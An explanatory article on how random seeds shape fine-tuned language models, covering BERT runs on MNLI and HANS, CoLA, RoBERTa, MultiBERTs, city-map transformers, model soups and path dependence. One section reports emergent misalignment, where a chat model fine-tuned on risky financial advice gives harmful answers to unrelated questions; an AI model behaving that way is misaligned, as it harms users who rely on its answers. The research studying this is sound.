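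It is also possible that only some runs change, as Murty et al. and Qin et al. both found in networks trained from scratch. The published averages and medians for BERT cannot show whether this happens, because five runs that each jumped from 5% to 85% at a different epoch would average to a gentle slope like the one Tu et al. plotted. Their five runs still differed after long training, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over both halves of the lexical overlap examples. The spread of the 100 runs was 12 points on HANS-LO alone, or about 6 points over both halves. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the comparison suggests that longer training raised the scores without making the runs much more alike.

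An experiment would distinguish all of these cases if it plotted a separate HANS-LO curve for each of a few dozen seeds, saved a copy of each model at every epoch, and measured convexity gaps both between runs and between copies from the same run.

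## What makes runs split or agree

BERT runs split into two groups on both MNLI and QQP, but such a clear split is less common than simple disagreement between runs. Juneja and colleagues also tried a third task, another pretrained model and a different training recipe, and each gave different results. Other studies varied the pretraining seed, which was the same for all 100 MNLI runs, or looked for the same effect in newer models.

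### One run in 48 on a grammar task

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains example sentences from linguistics papers, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The in-distribution test sentences come from the same papers as the training data, while the out-of-distribution ones come from other papers, so a model needs some general ability to recognise unacceptable English beyond the rules discussed in the training papers.

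Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoLA 48 times. Nearly all the runs were well connected, and every substantial convexity gap involved the same run. The table gives Matthews correlations, which measure how well predicted labels match true ones (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect labelling).

| Test | Other 47 runs, mean (standard deviation) | Run that stood apart | Difference in standard deviations |
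|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, in-distribution | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 | 0.06 below |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 | 2.6 above |

The disconnected CoLA run was average on in-distribution sentences but the best of all 48 runs on sentences from other papers. On MNLI, the smaller group did worse on HANS-LO, so runs outside the main group can generalize better or worse than those in it. Differences in general quality could plausibly also explain the MNLI and QQP clusters, but not the disconnected CoLA run, because its in-distribution score was average.

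The evidence still comes from a single run. Its score alone is unremarkable, because if scores are normally distributed, the best of 48 runs would be at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean about one time in five. It is stronger evidence that the disconnected run was also the best out-of-distribution run, which would happen only one time in 48 if barriers were unrelated to generalization.

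The choice of training program also matters. Juneja and colleagues used a different program for CoLA than for the other tasks because it produced more pronounced barriers. That program gives every run the same starting head, so the runs differed only in the order of the training examples. This difference was apparently enough to separate one run from the others. The researchers think chance probably determined whether such a run appeared at all. One run in 48 is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 11%.

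It is unclear why CoLA runs split so much less than MNLI runs. One possible reason is that CoLA has only about 8,500 training examples, so six passes take roughly 1,600 steps, compared with 36,800 for an MNLI run, and the runs have less time to move apart. Another is that CoLA examples are single sentences, while MNLI and QQP are about how two sentences are related, which makes a shortcut based on shared words possible. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

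Juneja and colleagues offer two possible reasons why image classifiers fine-tuned from the same weights tend to share a basin. First, image classifiers may rely mostly on local textures and curves, whereas interpreting a sentence correctly requires a consistent structure across the whole sentence. Second, the earlier image experiments used settings where training is known to be almost linear at first, so a run's basin may be determined while the loss surface is still nearly convex. They did not test either explanation.

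### RoBERTa: barriers without clusters

RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT and without the task of judging whether one passage follows another. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa's MNLI runs, which form no clear clusters, did much better on HANS-LO than BERT's.

The RoBERTa runs did not form blocks of well-connected runs, but the barriers between them were about as large as those among the heavily clustered BERT runs. The measurements therefore do not support the conclusion that the RoBERTa runs all share one basin. Each run may settle in its own slightly separate place, rather than most runs settling in the same two or three places.

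A master's thesis by Diender (2023), *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, supports this. Diender fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with 30 seeds and compared the runs with the published results of the 100 BERT runs. RoBERTa averaged 86% on ordinary MNLI pairs, BERT averaged 84%, and RoBERTa also generalized better to HANS. But RoBERTa's runs shared a smaller proportion of their mistakes. The number of pairs that two runs both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong, was about two thirds for BERT and about half for RoBERTa.

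Suppose that each run gets a share e of the pairs wrong and that the overlap is J. The share of pairs that exactly one of the two runs gets right is then

2e(1 − J)/(1 + J).

For BERT this is 2 × 0.16 × (1/3)/(5/3), or 6.4%. For RoBERTa it is 2 × 0.14 × 0.5/1.5, or 9.3%. So RoBERTa, the better model, varied more from seed to seed in which pairs it got right.

Diender also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement). It was 0.76 for BERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa. The thesis describes this as agreement on all predictions, but the values fit agreement on whether each answer was right or wrong. If so, they confirm the calculation but add no new information. The BERT and RoBERTa runs used different training setups, which may explain part of the gap between their kappa values.

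Better pretraining can therefore raise HANS accuracy without making runs agree. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a simple two-way split like BERT's may be a sign that a model could still benefit from longer pretraining. RoBERTa differs from BERT in several ways, so we cannot tell from comparing them whether longer pretraining is the cause. Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining did not reliably make BERT more stable.

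### Training the head before the rest

The recipe matters as well. In ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained layers start to change while the classifier head is still random. Let h be the 768 numbers that represent a sentence pair, w_k the head's weights for label k, and p_k the probability that the model gives to that label. For an example with correct label y, the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

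w_y − Σ p_k w_k,

where the sum covers all the labels. At the start, the head's weights are random and each p_k is near one third. The direction that comes to mean "entailment" therefore depends on the seed. Two seeds choose almost perpendicular directions, since the cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04. The pretrained layers then adapt to this arbitrary choice from the first step.

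Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning the whole network at once can distort pretrained features, and proposed training the head alone first and the rest of the network afterwards. While the head trains alone, the pretrained layers are frozen, so the loss is convex in the head's weights and every seed approaches roughly the same head. When the pretrained layers start training, their first gradients are therefore nearly the same in every run.

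When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in this way, the convexity gaps shrank a lot and the strong clusters disappeared, although one mild outlier remained. The random head is therefore a plausible cause of much of the split, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, because a trained head also makes the early changes to the pretrained layers gentler, whatever the seed. Fine-tuning on MNLI with one fixed random head and many data orders would be a cleaner test.

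The distribution of HANS-LO scores shifted only slightly, even though the barriers had largely gone. If barriers kept runs on different strategies, removing them should have brought the runs' scores closer together. This is some of the better evidence that runs can treat shared words differently even without barriers between them.

### What pretraining seeds change

The 100 MNLI runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so they characterize those weights very precisely but provide much less evidence about BERT as a method. To allow comparisons between sets of pretrained weights, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and a different order of the text each time. Kwok and colleagues later used these models in their copying experiment.

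Sellam and colleagues tested the 25 pretrained models for gender bias with Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences about 60 occupations. In each sentence, a model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly a model links each occupation to male or female pronouns and the real share of men and women in it. For each pretrained model, they trained five classifiers with different seeds.

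Accuracy was nearly the same for every pretraining seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. As with HANS-LO, models with similar accuracy differed widely on a test of how they reached their answers. Some of the variation in bias came from the classifiers' seeds, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part of it to pretraining.

The comparison favours the pretraining seed, however, because BERT's own weights were frozen while the classifiers trained, so a new classifier seed could change only a small network on top. In the MNLI runs, the fine-tuning seed can affect all 110 million weights, and HANS-LO accuracy varied by up to 50 points between seeds with pretraining held fixed.

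Sellam and colleagues also show how easily one can mistake a property of a few models for a property of a method. They compared two ways of reducing bias by swapping the gender of pronouns in the pretraining text, either for 50,000 extra steps at the end or throughout pretraining. Swapping throughout gave a lower average bias score, 0.19 against 0.26. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly resampled their results and recomputed it. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the pretraining seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the difference was no longer significant. A study of a single pretrained model cannot account for variation between pretraining seeds.

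### 278 models that differ only in their pretraining seed

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, by Yang and Park, gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of seed. Its main experiment uses small transformers and an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text contains only statements about how the cities relate, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appears as a code such as "p_6400", and the text never gives its coordinates, so the model has to infer something like a map.

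The researchers pretrained 278 such models, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each one to state the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The fine-tuning questions used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed cities from the two groups. Answers within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

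The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other, but their scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models scored above 0.205, the level that the researchers treat as evidence of any generalization, and only 15 reached 0.30. Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would be in the top 15, as only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among them, about what a random choice would give. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning was no better a predictor, since the typical model got 89% of them right whether or not it could handle mixed questions.

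Models with similar losses might still have differed in training progress, so Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss. Their scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the same models' scores after full pretraining.

They then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each. They chose the seven to cover the whole range of quality and labeled each model based on its best score in the main experiment.

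| Pretrained model | Lowest of 14 runs | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The fine-tuning seed changed the outcome substantially only for the borderline models. In these 98 runs, the pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance, but the deliberate choice of very good and very poor models inflates that figure. In a second test with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the standard deviation was 0.036 between models and 0.021 between runs of the same model. The share of variance due to pretraining is therefore about

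0.036² / (0.036² + 0.021²) = 0.75,

or 73.6% by the researchers' own calculation from unrounded figures.

The experiment makes the fine-tuning seed look less important than it is for BERT. The models tested write their answers as text and need no new classifier head, so the seed changes only the order of the examples. Most of them also score close to guessing, so no seed could lower their scores much.

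The borderline models may be the best comparison for BERT on HANS. A pretrained model that can hardly use word order should fail with every seed, and one that uses it readily should succeed with every seed. BERT may be in between, because it can learn to handle word order but MNLI has very few examples that reward doing so. Small random differences in training would then matter a great deal. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 BERT models on MNLI five times to measure ordinary accuracy. Repeating those 125 runs with HANS-LO as the test would show how much of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy comes from the pretraining seed and how much from the fine-tuning seed.

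Yang and Park also asked whether the starting weights or the data order makes a pretrained model good. They took ten seeds and pretrained 90 new models, one for every combination of one seed's starting weights with another's data order. A seed's original score was barely correlated with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best new model scored 0.36, although the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. Good results thus seem to need a lucky combination of starting weights and data order, but with only one model for each combination, the experiment cannot separate that from other randomness in training.

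### Copying what a good model has learned

Differences between pretraining seeds could lie in a model's outputs or in how it represents the cities internally. To find out which matters, Yang and Park made poor models imitate good ones in two ways. One method continued pretraining while pulling the poor model's activations in layer 5 of 6 toward those of a good model, by adding

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

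to the loss, where h₅ is the output of layer 5 for text x. This term stayed in place during fine-tuning. The other method trained the poor model to give the same probabilities for the next character as the good one.

Copying the representation raised two poor models from under 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying the outputs left both at 0.07, even though the imitation worked. The poor models' predictions matched the good models' on 81% of characters before copying, and on 83% in one case and 84% in the other afterward. The models already agreed on most of the text, so their pretraining outputs contained little information about which would generalize.

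The Pythia language models gave a similar result. Copying a representation raised the weakest small model's score to 0.403, from 0.222 with ordinary fine-tuning. Copying outputs left scores close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, even though next-word agreement was 92% to 96%. The method succeeded only partly. In a separate version of the city experiment, imitation achieved a score of 0.28, while giving the model the true coordinates raised its score from 0.17 to 0.90.

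Models with poor representations still learned the fine-tuning task, apparently by changing their representations to fit it. City models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse, with a correlation of −0.40. When the researchers added a penalty for changing layer 5, the poor models could no longer learn the task well, and accuracy on ordinary questions became a better predictor of generalization. This resembles the feature distortion that concerned Kumar and colleagues. It also suggests checking whether lexical MNLI runs have changed the pretrained weights more than syntax-aware ones.

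The study shows that the outcome depends strongly on the pretraining seed, but it did not measure loss barriers between the models, so it cannot show whether the models that generalize form a group in weight space. Comparing separately pretrained models along a straight line would first require some matching of their neurons.

### Looking for separate minima in newer models

Emergent misalignment is a broader change in behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. For instance, a chatbot fine-tuned on risky financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A second basin would be useful here if runs that ended in it learned the narrow task without the broad harm.

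Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach such a solution by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice. Runs with lower training loss generally became more misaligned, so the researchers looked for pairs in which the run with the lower loss also had the better alignment score, as judged by another language model on a scale of 0 to 100. A large gap in alignment scores within such a pair could mean that the lower-loss run had found a different solution.

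With 24 questions about harmful topics, the largest difference was 14.4 points. It fell to 9.1 points with 50 questions, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with all 320. If the 14.4-point difference were only sampling noise, it would shrink to about 4 points with 320 questions, so a second minimum isn't needed to explain the difference that remained. The final training loss predicted the alignment score well on the 320 questions, with a correlation of 0.84.

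However, the search covered only 18 combinations (nine learning-rate schedules at two learning rates) on one model and one dataset. If 12% of runs belonged to a separate group, as on MNLI, 18 independent runs would include none from that group about one time in ten. If the rate were one in 48, as on CoLA, they would include none about two times in three. The researchers varied schedules, not random seeds, and measured no barriers, so they acknowledge that the runs may lie in different minima that all produce the same misalignment. They also used only LoRA, which may itself keep runs close together.

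A second recent study, *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026), did measure linear connectivity between seeds. It fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-weight model that reads a text and picks one of several described options. Laya builds on ModernBERT, a later relative of BERT. Four runs used the same 2,818 synthetic training examples with different seeds and averaged 92.1% on 743 test questions.

On the line between two of these runs, accuracy dipped at most 0.7 points below the average of the two ends, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.5. Between two runs of another recipe, the dip was 0.1 points, and its interval included zero. Even the larger dip amounts to about five questions, and it occurred a tenth of the way from one end, where sampling noise is a likelier explanation than a barrier in the middle. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy, not loss, so they could have missed a modest barrier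 in the loss.

Any two of the four runs still disagreed on 9.5% of all test decisions on average. The difference was larger on a test that attached the options' names to the wrong descriptions, so that a model had to read the descriptions to answer correctly. Two of the seeds scored 37.1% and 44.8% on it, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. Like HANS, this test detects whether a model relies on a surface cue, here the name of an option. Answers changed gradually along the line between the one pair of runs for which it was measured. The two ends disagreed on 8.3% of decisions, and the midpoint disagreed with each end on 4% to 5%.

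These results are consistent with those from RoBERTa and head-first training, where runs can differ in behaviour without falling into separate groups. They also make the clean two-way split on MNLI look like a special case, although two runs from one recipe are far too few to rule out a rare second group.

### Why averaging weights works less well on text

Whether runs share a basin has a practical consequence for model soups. A soup is a single model whose weights are the average of several runs' weights,

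θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k)/k.

A model soup, which averages the weights of several runs, takes no more compute to use than one run. Wortsman and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2022, found that soups improve image classifiers but help less with text. Juneja and colleagues suggest this is because the average of runs from different basins can land on the barrier between them.

The size of the MNLI clusters shows how often this would happen. With 88 syntax-aware runs and 12 lexical ones, two runs picked at random come from different clusters with probability

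2 × (88 × 12)/(100 × 99) = 0.21.

Five runs have a 48% chance of including at least one from each cluster. Averaging within one cluster works better, since a mixture of two runs from the same cluster has a lower MNLI loss than either run. Sorting runs by their convexity gaps before averaging should therefore help, though Juneja and colleagues did not try it. Averaging many runs could still cause problems within a cluster, because they found a central barrier among three runs from the same cluster.

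Laya's seeds had little or no barrier between them, and averaging the runs did no harm. A soup of all four runs scored 0.3 points above their average, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Soups of two runs gained 0.4 points, and soups of three gained 0.8. Soups of two runs from the other recipe gained 1.1 points.

Head-first training should make averaging the weights of several runs safer, because the runs end up closer together. But Juneja and colleagues note that it leaves less to gain from combining the runs' predictions, which works best when the runs make different mistakes.

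### Path dependence

A training process is path dependent if seemingly irrelevant details, such as the random seed, change how the finished model behaves, and path independent if every run ends with roughly the same behaviour. AI alignment researchers care about this difference because they want to predict a model's behaviour from how it was trained. If training is path independent, a careful study of one run would apply to the others. Otherwise, two models could do equally well on every test before release and behave differently in a situation the tests did not cover, so each finished model would need its own inspection.

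They cite the BERT result as a concrete example of the second case. The loss surface for ordinary data also shows some sign that the runs differ, even without the diagnostic set. If something similar held for larger models, a developer might detect an undesirable way of generalizing before finding the situations that trigger it.

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that large language models should be especially path dependent. On this view, BERT's runs split because its pretraining stopped long before the model had learned all it could, while longer pretraining gives models such as RoBERTa one dominant set of features that every run uses. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once, so they would be more like BERT, and different seeds would lead them to solve a task in different ways.

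The evidence for this argument is weak. Barriers between RoBERTa runs are as large as those between BERT runs, and the RoBERTa runs overlap less than the BERT runs in which MNLI pairs they classify correctly. Kwok and colleagues found that barriers grew with pretraining in OLMo, the opposite of what the argument implies.

Behaviour on unfamiliar data depends on the seed in BERT's treatment of syntax, its gender bias, the city models and Laya's handling of misleading names, and in each case ordinary test scores are poor predictors of the differences. Emergent misalignment is the main exception so far, since there the training loss predicted the broad behaviour well. The claim that runs settle into a few distinct strategies with barriers between them has less support, and most of it comes from BERT fine-tuned on MNLI.

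Most of the variation in the city models came from pretraining, so pretraining is also a place to look for path dependence. A developer who pretrains one large model and then fine-tunes it many times would see only the variation that comes from fine-tuning. Seeing the rest would require pretraining the model again, which is too expensive to do often for the largest models.
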